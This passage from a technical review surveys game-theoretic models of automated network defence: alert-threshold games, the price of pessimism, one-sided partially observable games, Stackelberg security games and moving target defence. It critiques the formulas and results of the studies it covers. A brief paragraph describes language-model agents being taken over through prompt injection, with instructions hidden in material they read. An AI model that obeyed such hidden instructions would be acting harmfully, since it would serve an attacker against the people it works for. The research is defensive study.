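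This calculation is easy because both types ignore earlier rounds. If a type's next action depends on its earlier ones, the defender has to consider every sequence of actions that could have produced the alerts. With two possible actions per round, there are about a million such sequences after 20 rounds.

HBA needs the actual history and the current state, and this defender knows neither. The attacker also sees a different history from the defender's and may act on a guess about which alerts the defender has seen, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Galinkin and colleagues therefore don't use HBA in their 2022 model of network intrusions and leave a version of HBA that handles hidden states to future work.

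A best response still exists in principle. If each hypothesised type is a program that takes the attacker's observations as input, the defender faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the attacker's type, the true state of the network and everything the attacker has seen. For most networks, this POMDP is far too large to solve exactly, and the defender would also have to know what each type of attacker can see.

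### A game of alerts and shutdowns

Galinkin and colleagues add alert probabilities to Albrecht's definition of a stochastic Bayesian game. Their payoff function has no type argument, although they write that a player's type determines the payoffs. A modeller who wants attackers with different aims has to restore that argument.

They then solve a much smaller game with only one kind of attacker, which therefore tests the effect of hidden states but not of hidden types. At each step, the attacker either infects one more computer or leaves, and the defender either does nothing or shuts the network down. If the attacker leaves first, the attacker scores the number of infected computers and the defender loses the same amount. If the defender shuts the network down first, both get nothing. A shutdown with no attacker present carries a large penalty, because otherwise the defender would shut the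 network down at the start.

Each attack triggers an alert with probability $p$. Independently, a false alarm occurs at each step with probability $q$. The chance of at least one of these is $p + q - pq$, which counts as a single alert. The defender sees only the number of alerts and shuts down according to a threshold chosen in advance:

$$Th = \Big\lfloor \Big\lceil \tfrac{1}{p} \Big\rceil (p + q - pq) \Big\rfloor$$

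The brackets round $1/p$ up and the final result down. An attacker takes $1/p$ actions on average to trigger an alert. The threshold is the number of alerts, real and false, that the defender expects by then.

| $p$ | $q$ | Threshold | Average steps to reach it with an attacker present | Average steps with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
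| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 10 |

Galinkin and colleagues call this threshold optimal for the defender and want it to be high enough that an attacker is almost certainly present when the defender shuts down. But the formula omits both the loss from a mistaken shutdown and the probability that an attacker is present. In the middle row, alerts reach the threshold almost as quickly in a network with no attacker as in one under attack.

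The simulation compares three attackers. The full-knowledge attacker knows $p$, $q$ and the threshold, and can watch the alert count. The partial-knowledge attacker knows $p$ and $q$ and can therefore work out the threshold, but has to decide in advance how many computers to infect. The zero-knowledge attacker sees only its own infections and has ten attempts to learn when to stop. Galinkin and colleagues tried 20 values each of $p$ and $q$ between 0.01 and 0.99, and ran a million trials for each of the 400 combinations.

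| Attacker's knowledge | Mean score over all settings | Highest average score at any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.47 | 113.09 |
| Partial | 3.82 | 72.07 |
| Zero | 2.38 | 16.29 |

They also found that $p$ affected the attacker's score much more than $q$ did, and suggest that a defender may accept more false alarms in return for better detection. For the fully informed attacker, this follows from the threshold formula. More false alarms raise the threshold in about the same proportion as they speed up the alerts, so the attacker still has about $1/p$ steps. The attacker's score doesn't count the investigations the defender wastes on false alarms, so it can't show how many false alarms are worth accepting.

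### Checking the attacker's formula

The partly informed attacker plans to take this many actions:

$$\frac{1 - p - q + pq}{p}$$

Galinkin and colleagues derive their formula from the average number of alert-free steps before the alerts reach the threshold. The formula leaves out the steps that trigger alerts, even though the attacker also infects a computer on those steps. It also uses the threshold's value before rounding down.

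Rounding matters most when alerts are rare. At $p = q = 0.01$, the defender expects 1.99 alerts and rounds this down to a threshold of 1. The attacker plans about 98 actions, although the first alert arrives after about 50 actions on average. The chance of at most one alert during the plan is about 0.41, which matches the reported win rate of 0.41012. If the defender rounded up to 2, the attacker's win rate would be about 0.68.

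The match also shows that the simulated defender waited longer than the one the paper describes, who shuts down as soon as the count reaches the threshold. Under that rule, the attacker would lose at the first alert and so win only about 14 per cent of the time. The fully informed attacker also could not average more than 100 infections at any setting, yet the highest reported average is 113. The reported results fit a defender who waits for one alert more than the threshold.

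At other settings the formula makes the attacker too careful. With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, the attacker stops after five infections. Five actions can't produce more than five alerts, so this attacker always gets away and scores 5. Seven infections would succeed about 90 per cent of the time and score 6.3 on average. The gap between 9.47 and 3.82 therefore reflects a poor plan as well as missing information. More knowledge can't hurt an attacker in this game, who is free to ignore it, but these figures don't measure exactly how much it helps.

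### Is an attacker present at all?

The threshold game starts with an attacker in the network. Most of the time, a real network has none, and every response to a false alarm is wasted. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, therefore have the defender keep a probability $\mu$ that an attacker is present. The chance of an alert at each step is then

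$$(1-\mu)\,q + \mu\,(p + q - pq)$$

The defender needs several alerts to be confident that an attacker is present, whereas one would be proof if there were no false alarms. Suppose $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.1$ and the initial $\mu$ is 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each alert multiplies the odds that an attacker is present by 0.64/0.1 = 6.4, and each quiet step multiplies them by 0.4. One alert raises the probability to 6 per cent, two in a row to 29 per cent, three to 73 per cent and four to 94 per cent. The defender responds once the probability passes a limit that depends on the value of the network and the cost of responding.

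(The paper's printed formula for this update integrates a probability density over its whole range, so it gives 1 whatever the alerts were. Bayes' rule does what the text describes.)

A fully informed attacker can see $\mu$ and leave just before it passes the limit. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence has to infer the defender's suspicion from visible responses, such as losing control of a computer.

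### The price of pessimism

The main experiment in *The Price of Pessimism* tests which attacker a defender should train against. It uses Yawning Titan, a simulator of network attacks, which Galinkin and colleagues extended with false alarms and attackers that learn. Each game takes place on a random network of 50 computers. The attacker spreads ransomware and wins by controlling more than 80 per cent of the computers. The defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out for 500 steps.

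The attacker can try an ordinary attack, which may fail, or a more costly "zero-day" attack, which exploits an unknown flaw and always works. It can also move between computers it controls, wait, or end the game and collect its reward. The defender can scan for infections (at a cost of 0.5), make a computer slightly harder to attack (1.5), make it almost safe (4), or restore it to its original state (6). Winning earns the defender 5,000.

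Both sides were programmes that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender against an "optimistic" attacker, which saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and another against a "pessimistic" attacker, which saw everything the defender saw. They then tested both defenders for 500 games against each kind of attacker.

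The defender trained pessimistically did worse on average. Each defender was relatively better and more consistent in the setting it had trained in, but the optimistic one handled a change of opponent better. Both did well against a scripted attacker that was new to them.

| Defender's action | Share after pessimistic training | Share after optimistic training |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.4% |
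| Scan | 3.22% | 3.19% |
| Reduce vulnerability | 16.1% | 20.68% |
| Make safe | 38.83% | 41.33% |
| Restore | 41.85% | 33.4% |

Galinkin and colleagues attribute the result to overreaction, since the pessimistic defender restored computers more often. But this can explain only a small part of any large difference in scores. Under the listed action penalties, the pessimistic defender lost about 4.3 points per action and the optimistic one about 4.0, a difference of at most 170 points over 500 steps. A win is worth 5,000 points, so the scores depend mostly on how often each defender won.

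The training seems to be part of the problem. The pessimistic defender started well, but its opponent soon learned to beat it, and it then minimised its losses instead of trying to win. Longer training made it worse. The two sides learned independently, so each faced an opponent that kept changing, and Galinkin and colleagues acknowledge that this method can get stuck on poor strategies. A defender with an optimal plan against an informed attacker might have done much better in both tests.

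The evidence also comes from one simulator and one type of attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 25 specialists in universities, industry and government. It describes Yawning Titan as a low-fidelity, abstract simulator meant for quick experiments. It also recommends repeating the whole training from several random starting points, because learning programmes can vary greatly between runs. The 500 test games measure how well two particular trained defenders play, but not how much their performance depended on luck in training.

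In a second experiment, attackers followed a rule for acting under uncertainty, the restricted Bayes/Hurwicz criterion. The attacker mixes three learned strategies: its usual strategy, one suited to a defender who does nothing, and one suited to a defender who sees everything. As it notices more responses, it relies less on its usual strategy. The rule made little difference against the optimistic defender. The pessimistic defender still did much worse against attackers with zero knowledge than against those with full knowledge.

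Pessimism can lower the defender's expected payoff even when the defender plans perfectly. In the running example with one round left and the original prior, the defender expects a strike with probability 0.28. The expected payoff is 1.6 from monitoring and 0.78 from isolating. A defender who plans for an attacker bent on causing harm expects a certain strike, and so isolates to get 0.2 instead of the −2 from monitoring. Isolating lowers the expected payoff by 0.82 if the prior is right and raises it by 2.2 if the attacker is certain to strike. Pessimism is therefore the better choice if the chance of facing such an attacker is above about 27 per cent.

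### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case plan gives the defender a guarantee if the defender can calculate it. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that partially observable stochastic games, in which every player sees only part of what happens, are too general to solve in practice. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) explains that the main obstacle is again players' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

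They remove this obstacle by assuming that the attacker sees everything except the defender's choice in the current step. The attacker can then work out what the defender believes from the defender's past actions and alerts. The defender doesn't have to model the attacker's beliefs about the state, because the attacker knows the state. This assumption makes the game one-sided, and the game is also zero-sum.

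The earlier paper by Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, sets out the method. The defender starts with a probability $b(s)$ for each state $s$. After taking action $a$ and seeing an observation $o$, such as an alert, the defender calculates a new belief about the next state $s'$:

$$b^{a,o}(s') \;\propto\; \sum_{s}\sum_{a'} b(s)\;\pi_2(a' \mid s)\;T(o, s' \mid s, a, a')$$

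Here $a'$ is an attacker's action, $\pi_2$ is the attacker's strategy for the current step, and $T$ is the probability of the observation together with the next state. False alarms and missed attacks enter through $T$. The sign $\propto$ means that the defender rescales the results so they add up to 1. The value of a belief then follows from a version of Shapley's equation:

$$V(b) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}\Big[R(b,\pi_1,\pi_2) + \gamma\sum_{a,o}\pi_1(a)\,\Pr(o \mid a,\pi_2)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

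$R$ is the defender's average immediate payoff and $\pi_1$ is the defender's strategy for the current step.

Because the attacker knows the starting state, each complete defender strategy has a fixed worst-case value for each starting state. The strategy's overall value is the average of these values weighted by the defender's belief, so it is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The defender can choose the best strategy for each belief, so $V$ is the highest of many such lines at each point and is therefore convex. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on $V$. It simulates play to find the beliefs where the bounds are furthest apart, improves the bounds there, and repeats until the gap at the starting belief is small enough.

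The belief update uses the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so the defender's belief may be wrong if the attacker plays differently. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the defender's whole plan of responses to observations, whose value Horák and colleagues calculate against the attacker's best reply. An attacker who is less informed or less skilled can't push the defender's expected payoff below the guaranteed value.

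The defender also doesn't need a list of attacker types. The guarantee covers a thief, a saboteur or a careless employee, whatever their goals, as long as the model's actions, transition probabilities and alert rates are correct. But the guarantee may be low, like the 0.2 in the running example, and the defender gives up the chance to use what is known about likely attackers.

Game size also limits the general algorithm. Horák and colleagues solved games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions, but a network of 50 computers, each either infected or not, has about $10^{15}$ states. The algorithm therefore can't be applied directly to the full game behind the price of pessimism.

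Researchers have since varied the assumptions. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis on automated intrusion response, still assumes that the attacker knows the state, the defender's actions and the defender's observations. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, consider players who take turns and whose actions are public, so an informed player gives away information by acting, as in the repeated games of Aumann and Maschler. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, no longer require either side to see everything. Their algorithm provably comes as close as desired to an optimal solution in finite time, but it may still be too slow for a large network.

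### When the attacker's knowledge changes the best defence

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares three levels of attacker knowledge without training either side by trial and error. The defender places a few detectors on a map of possible attack routes, then returns at random times to secure any place where a detector found something. Between these visits, the attacker moves towards a target. The attacker may see where the detectors are, have only probabilistic beliefs about them, or know nothing about them.

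An example from their paper shows how a worst-case plan can miss an opportunity. An attacker can reach the target through B or C, each with a success rate of 0.8, or take a longer route through D and E with a success rate of 0.35. The defender can put a detector at one of these four places. An attacker who sees the detector avoids it and succeeds with probability 0.8 wherever the detector is, so a worst-case planner has no reason to prefer B to D.

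Now suppose the attacker can't see the detector and thinks C is slightly more likely to have it. The attacker goes through B, and a defender who foresees this protects B and stops the attack. (Kouam and Rass have the attacker choose the place it thinks is better protected, but swapping the labels corrects this.)

The defender can also do better without knowing the attacker's beliefs. If the defender secretly picks B or C with equal probability, no attacker can succeed with probability above 0.4. Kouam and Rass rule this out because organisations find random defences hard to carry out. Horák and colleagues allow it in their games because the attacker doesn't see the defender's current choice. Assuming that the attacker knows the defender's methods is therefore much less pessimistic than assuming that the attacker also sees the latest random draw.

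On realistic maps, the results depended on the layout. The map of a mobile industrial robot had 16 places, one of which lay on many of the routes, and all three assumptions gave the same defence. With five detectors, the attacker's success rate was 0.025, compared with 0.167 when the defender guarded the shortest route. The map of a web application had 33 places and several separate routes, and the best defence depended on what the attacker knew. The worst-case plan did worse there when attackers had only partial beliefs.

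Kouam and Rass calculated these plans directly, so a failure of training can't explain this loss from pessimism. However, they assume the defender knows how the attacker's beliefs are distributed, which few defenders could know. They also assume that detectors never miss an attack and that the defender never learns from alerts, so the study leaves out the false alarms that made the state uncertain.

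Evidence from a second simulator, CybORG, is less clear. An international series of competitions for automated defenders uses CybORG, which includes two standard attackers. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) explains that B-Line knows the network's layout in advance and heads for its target, while Meander moves at random. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) describes a test in which a defender trained against one attacker and then faced the other. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

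| Attacker in training | Attacker in the test | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Meander | B-Line | −15.93 ± 5.24 |
| B-Line | Meander | −20.76 ± 14.52 |

The defender prepared for the better-informed attacker scored lower, as we would expect if pessimistic assumptions hurt performance. But the margins of error overlap, and the two defenders faced different opponents. A fair comparison would test both against the same attacker.

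### Training against several kinds of attacker

A defender who doesn't know which attacker will come can prepare for more than one. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) added a second type to their game, an intruder who only wants data from one valuable computer. Here the types do have different payoffs. The defender detects 60 per cent of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 10 per cent.

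Galinkin and colleagues compared four defenders. One trained only against ransomware and another only against the data thief. A third trained against both in random order. The fourth also trained against both, but learned a separate strategy for each and a rule for switching between them. On average, the defenders trained against both types did better than those trained against only one.

The switching defender had the highest mean score across the two types, 383.28. The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the games, and by that measure the defender with a single strategy for both types came first, with −326.01. Before costs, a win earns 5,000 and a loss earns nothing, so the negative score means that even this defender usually lost, and a minority of wins lifted the ordinary means above zero.

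Variety in training also helped in CybORG. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained only against Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained against both attackers. The same study tested defenders against new attackers, with a slower, human intruder in mind. In the worst case, an earlier defender's score fell by 1,982 per cent. A defender whose input included the connections between computers adapted much better.

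Hicks and colleagues advise against relying on attackers with a fixed strategy. They also warn against letting a defender learn from "magic" observations, such as direct readouts from a simulator of which computers the attacker controls. These are unavailable in a real network, where the defender has only logs and alerts.

Another way to get variety is to let the game generate the attackers. *CyGym* (2025) describes a simulated network in which the attacker knows which computers it has taken over and the defender doesn't, though both know how likely each kind of network is. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, look for an equilibrium in such simulators by building up a collection of strategies:

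1. Estimate the payoffs for every pairing of a defender's strategy with an attacker's.
2. Find an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table.
3. Train a new best response for each side, add it to the collection and start again.

The first step takes the most computing time because each estimate needs many simulated games. Lanier and colleagues mainly simulate pairings that the equilibrium is likely to use and that their model is unsure about, and predict the payoffs for the rest. They proved that an error in a predicted payoff can't affect the result if the equilibrium uses neither strategy in that pairing.

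They measure success by exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching to another strategy in the collection. This measure does not cover attacks that nobody trained, so the method has a weakness similar to that of a type list that omits the true type. Repeatedly searching for best responses reduces the danger, but only as far as the training can find good attacks.

### Attackers run by AI

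*The Price of Pessimism* assumes that attackers will be human for the foreseeable future, so Galinkin and colleagues planned to add findings about how people judge risk. *COHORT* (2026) cites earlier experiments in the NetSecGame simulator, where large language models without any training on the task attacked at least as well as programmes trained for it.

Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, tested how well automated attackers cope with an unfamiliar network. They trained attackers on five versions of a company network, then tested them on a sixth; only the address ranges differed between versions. The new addresses disrupted many of the trained attackers. Agents based on language models succeeded most often, but they needed more computing power and sometimes repeated actions or tried impossible ones.

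These results weaken the link between an attacker's knowledge of a network and its performance there. In the 2022 threshold game, attackers with zero knowledge did badly because they had only ten attempts and no other source of information. A language model gives an attacker general knowledge of how networks and defences work, so an attacker who has never seen a particular network may still be dangerous on the first attempt. This attacker differs from both Meander, which wanders through the network, and the opponent in a one-sided game, who sees everything.

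AI systems can also be the targets. Lanier and colleagues built a game in which the computers on the network are language-model agents. The attacker takes them over with prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agents read. Neither side sees the whole state, and their interests aren't strictly opposed, so the one-sided method doesn't apply.

Zhu argues that assumptions of full rationality and perfect knowledge are becoming harder to defend in security. The assumption of limited knowledge may also weaken for attackers run by AI. Galinkin and colleagues expected their zero-knowledge attacker to approach the informed ones if it could keep trying. Software can easily repeat an attack against many similar networks and learn how often their defences raise alerts. A defender who expects this has more reason to plan for an informed attacker, even if today's typical intruder knows little.

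## Defenders who commit to a policy first

If attackers can learn how a defence behaves, the defender can choose a policy assuming they will study it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm moves before its rivals. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. In security games, the defender usually leads.

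The policy can be random, in which case the attacker knows the probabilities but not the next draw. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender also has a prior $P(\theta)$ over several attacker types. If $x(d)$ is the probability of defence $d$, and $a_\theta(x)$ is type $\theta$'s best response to the whole policy $x$, the defender chooses $x$ to maximise

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_d x(d)\; u_D\big(d,\, a_\theta(x)\big)$$

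In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each side takes the other's strategy as fixed. A defender who commits first instead considers how changing $x$ may change every type's response. If a type has several best responses, the usual convention is that it picks the one that is best for the defender, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Even without this convention, the defender can often induce that response by changing the policy slightly so that it becomes the type's only best response.

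### An example with two targets

Suppose a defender can guard either a plant's controller or its customer database on each shift. An attack on a guarded target achieves nothing. An attack on an unguarded one has these results:

| Unguarded target | Defender's loss | Thief's gain | Saboteur's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Database | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the attacker is certainly a thief and both sides choose at the same time, the defender guards each target half the time in equilibrium. The thief attacks the controller a quarter of the time, and the defender loses 1.5 on average.

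If the defender commits to guarding the controller on 51 per cent of shifts, the thief does better to attack the database every time, and the defender loses only 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 on average. Without the commitment, a defender who expected an attack on the database would always guard it, and the thief would then attack the controller.

A saboteur attacks the controller unless the defender guards it at least three quarters of the time. The defender must therefore choose between guarding it just over half the time, which diverts only thieves, and three quarters of the time, which diverts both types. If 20 per cent of attackers are saboteurs, the defender loses about 1.4 with the first policy and 1.5 with the second. If half are saboteurs, the losses are about 2 and 1.5. The second policy is better when saboteurs make up more than a quarter of attackers.

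Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues note in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games* that committing to a randomised policy never makes the leader worse off than in equilibrium. In their randomly generated games, where the leader could also send signals to the follower, most of the benefit of commitment came from being able to choose among equilibria, and the benefit shrank as the number of actions grew. Choosing among equilibria is also what helps the defender in the earlier game of privilege requests. With 10 per cent intruders, a defender who commits to permitting every request gets 0.7, the same as in the better equilibrium, and rules out the equilibrium in which nobody makes requests.

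### When an attacker can observe the policy

Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, justify assuming that attackers know the policy by noting that attackers can watch a target before they attack. But an attacker who watches sees the defender's individual choices and has to estimate the probabilities from them.

In the two-target example, a thief would have to watch about 10,000 shifts to be reasonably sure that the defender guards the controller 51 per cent of the time rather than 50. If the defender guards it 60 per cent of the time, about 100 shifts are enough. The defender then loses 1.2 instead of 1.02, but far more thieves will notice that the database is the better target. A real defender should therefore leave some margin beyond the theoretical switching point.

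### Moving target defence for a web application

An attacker who studies a website for weeks can use what they learn for as long as the site stays the same. Moving target defence switches a system among several configurations so that this knowledge becomes outdated. The policy is easy to observe, because anyone can see the system's current configuration whenever they probe it.

In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) built an application that could run in Python or PHP, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. They gave each attacker type the published software flaws that matched its skills.

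| Attacker type | Prior | Available attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (an unskilled user of ready-made tools) | 0.15 | 34 |
| Database hacker | 0.35 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | 0.50 | 48 |

These types could respond in nearly 440,000 combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but a standard optimisation programme could solve this one.

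The payoffs came from public severity scores. The system's administrators set the cost $K_{ij}$ of switching from configuration $i$ to $j$, from 2 for changing only the language to 9 or 10 for changing both language and database. The defender maximised the expected security payoff minus

$$\alpha \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of switching costs. The product $x_i x_j$ is the probability of using configuration $i$ and then $j$, because each choice ignores the one before.

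The best policy used only the two PostgreSQL configurations, each half the time. Its security payoff was −3.25 and its average switching cost was 1 per step. Choosing among all four configurations equally often was less secure, with a payoff of −5, and had a higher average switching cost of 4.25 per step.

Sengupta and colleagues then raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10. For $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 1.2, their solver returned a policy that uses all four configurations equally. This cannot be right, because by the formula above the PostgreSQL policy still has a slightly lower switching cost (5 instead of 5.25) and is more secure. The solver replaced the products $x_i x_j$ with approximations, which apparently caused the error.

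They also tested wrong priors over attacker types. Errors about database hackers and mainstream hackers did no harm, because these types kept using the same attacks. Underestimating the number of script kiddies moved the policy well away from the best one, although they were the least skilled type.

### Adding states

The switching cost depends on the current configuration, so a defender should be able to choose differently in each one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) allows this by treating the configuration as a state. In a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, each state has its own prior over attacker types, and its own actions, payoffs and transition probabilities. The defender commits to a policy for every state. Each attacker type then faces a Markov decision process, so it has a deterministic best response.

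Sengupta and Kambhampati look for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium by simulation, since few experts could supply all the payoffs and transition probabilities in advance. Their algorithm, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning, repeats these steps:

1. Draw an attacker type $i$ from the prior for the current state $s$.
2. Choose a defence $d$ and an attack $a$, usually from the current strategies but sometimes at random.
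3. Get both sides' payoffs and the next state $s'$ from the simulator.
4. Update the estimated long-term value of that pair of actions for each side. For the defender, with payoff $r$ and learning rate $\alpha$ (not the cost weight above), the update is

$$Q^{D,i}(s,d,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{D,i}(s,d,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V^D(s')\big]$$

5. Treat the estimates for state $s$ as the payoffs of a one-shot Bayesian Stackelberg game, and solve it to get new strategies for that state.

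The fifth step includes every attacker type, even though only one has just acted, because a change in the defender's policy may change how the others respond.

The defender practises against simulated attackers, so the algorithm never revises the prior. Sengupta and Kambhampati advise adding a Bayesian update if the defender can interact with real attackers.

In the web application, the learned policy beat uniform switching in all four states. It also beat the best one-state policy in the two configurations that policy uses, where its payoffs were close to zero, the highest possible value. Another learning method, which ignored the attackers' ability to adapt, did equally well in two states. In a third, it kept cycling because the attackers changed their response whenever it found a promising defence, and it did worse than even uniform switching.

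A second test, on placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network, had only one attacker type. The algorithm beat uniform choice and the rival learner in at least one of three states, and did slightly better than a method based on Nash equilibrium in one state.

### Policies that remember

Sengupta and Kambhampati prove that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium, but other work shows that such a result can't hold for all games of this kind. Vorobeychik and Singh published a theorem that a leader's policy never needs to depend on more than the current state, but withdrew it after Vincent Conitzer supplied a counterexample.

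In a security version of the counterexample, an intruder can wipe a server today, which gains the intruder almost nothing and does the defender great harm. Tomorrow the defender can give evidence to the police or keep it, and neither choice harms the defender. A defender who commits to reporting the intruder only if they wipe the server will deter the attack. A policy that depends only on the state can't deter it, because tomorrow's state is the same whatever the intruder did.

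Even among policies that depend only on the state, there may be none that is best from every starting state. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this, and another in which the usual method of repeated updates fails to converge. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes a two-state game with no stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

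Bucarey and colleagues prove that both problems disappear if the leader alone controls the transitions. The web application appears to meet this condition, since the defender picks the next configuration and attacks don't affect it. The cloud network does not, because a successful attack gives the intruder access to another machine.

### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a collection of small energy sources, such as solar panels and batteries, that one company runs as a single plant. The company often doesn't know the layout of the local grid, so it can't calculate what every voltage should be. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require knowing the layout.

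The operator makes small, secret changes to the output of some devices and looks for their effect on the voltage at others. If $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ are the changes in active and reactive power (the second does no net work but affects voltage), the voltage should change by about

$$\Delta V = x_p\,\Delta P + x_q\,\Delta Q + \text{noise}$$

The operator estimates $x_p$ and $x_q$ from earlier measurements. If the expected change in voltage is missing or distorted, someone may have tampered with the system.

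The attacker's profile has five parts: aggression $a$, stealth $s$, and the attack's abruptness, starting time and kind. An attacker can falsify measurements, alter commands to the devices or block messages. The attack's strength is proportional to $a(1-s)$, so observing it can't distinguish an attacker with aggression 0.8 and stealth 0.5 from one with aggression 0.4 and no stealth.

The defence works in repeated episodes:

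1. The detector reports whether it found the expected signal, how confident it is and what kind of attack it suspects.
2. A Gaussian process, which fits a smooth function and estimates its own uncertainty, turns these reports into a likelihood for each profile. Sampling from the prior and the likelihood together gives a posterior.
3. The mean and covariance of the posterior become the prior for the next episode.
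4. A Bayesian Stackelberg calculation suggests the changes in output that have the highest expected payoff under this belief.
5. A reinforcement learning programme chooses the actual changes. Its training rewards detection, and penalises both disturbance to the grid and departures from the suggestion.

Algikar and colleagues tested this on two standard model grids, one with 13 connection points and seven devices, the other with 123 connection points and 62 devices. The kind of attack changed during each test. In some tests the attacker's profile also drifted, and in the hardest the grid had been rewired since training. The table gives macro-F1 scores averaged over ten runs. Macro-F1 measures how well a method identifies the three kinds of attack, and a perfect score is 1. PPO and TD3 are common learning algorithms.

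| Method | 13 points, drifting attacker | 13 points, drifting attacker and rewired grid | 123 points, drifting attacker | 123 points, drifting attacker and rewired grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with game | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| TD3 alone | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PPO with game | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| PPO alone | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Random changes in output | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
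| Fixed alarm threshold | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

TD3 with the game had the highest average score in every condition. But adding the game made PPO worse in every condition, even though Algikar and colleagues conclude that their approach consistently outperforms learning alone. Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.25. TD3 with the game clearly beat TD3 alone on the larger grid, but its advantage over PPO alone could be due to chance. On the smaller grid, random changes did almost as well as the best method.

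The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. On the larger grid, the game raised the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.14 decibels, or about 3 per cent, while the score rose by 0.18.

The Stackelberg part of the model is weaker than its name suggests, because the attacker's payoff in the printed formula doesn't depend on the defender's action, so the attacker has no reason to respond to it. The changes in output also work only if they stay secret. Another printed formula gives the probability of missing an attack where it should give the probability of detecting one. As printed, it would favour weaker changes, but TD3 chose stronger ones with the game than without it, so the software probably uses the correct formula.

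### Attackers who misread the system

In *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied attackers who are uncertain about the system they attack. An attacker's type is their perception of the system's configuration. The defender knows the true configuration and how likely each perception is.

Zhang and colleagues study when a Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the game as each side sees it. When it is, neither side's behaviour surprises the other, so the attacker has no reason to suspect a mistake. Zhang and colleagues give a test for this based on linear equations, and state that it is always met when the attacker has a single, accurate perception of the game.

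The two-target example contradicts this. With only thieves, the defender guards each target half the time in the Stackelberg equilibrium, and the thief always attacks the database. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would rather guard the database every time. The defender's half of the claim still holds in this example, because guarding each target half the time is also the defender's Nash strategy. The guarding rates are also the same in both solutions when saboteurs are present. When the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies match, the defender can choose a policy without knowing whether attackers will observe it.

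### Which models are stochastic Bayesian games

| Model | Attacker types | States | Does the defender update beliefs about the type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application (2016) | Three | None | No |
| Web application (2020) | Three | Four configurations | No |
| Cloud network (2020) | One | Four stages of an attack | No |
| Virtual power plant (2026) | A continuous range of profiles | Only in the learning programme, not in the game | Yes |
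| Misread configuration (2024) | One for each perception | None | No |

Only the 2020 web application strictly meets Albrecht's definition of an SBG. The attacker's type is drawn again at every step from the same probabilities, so the type distribution is static and mixed in Albrecht's terms. The general Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game goes slightly beyond the definition, because the type distribution can depend on the state and the transitions can depend on the type. None of the five models includes both game states and learning about an attacker whose type stays fixed.

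### Commitment in intrusion response

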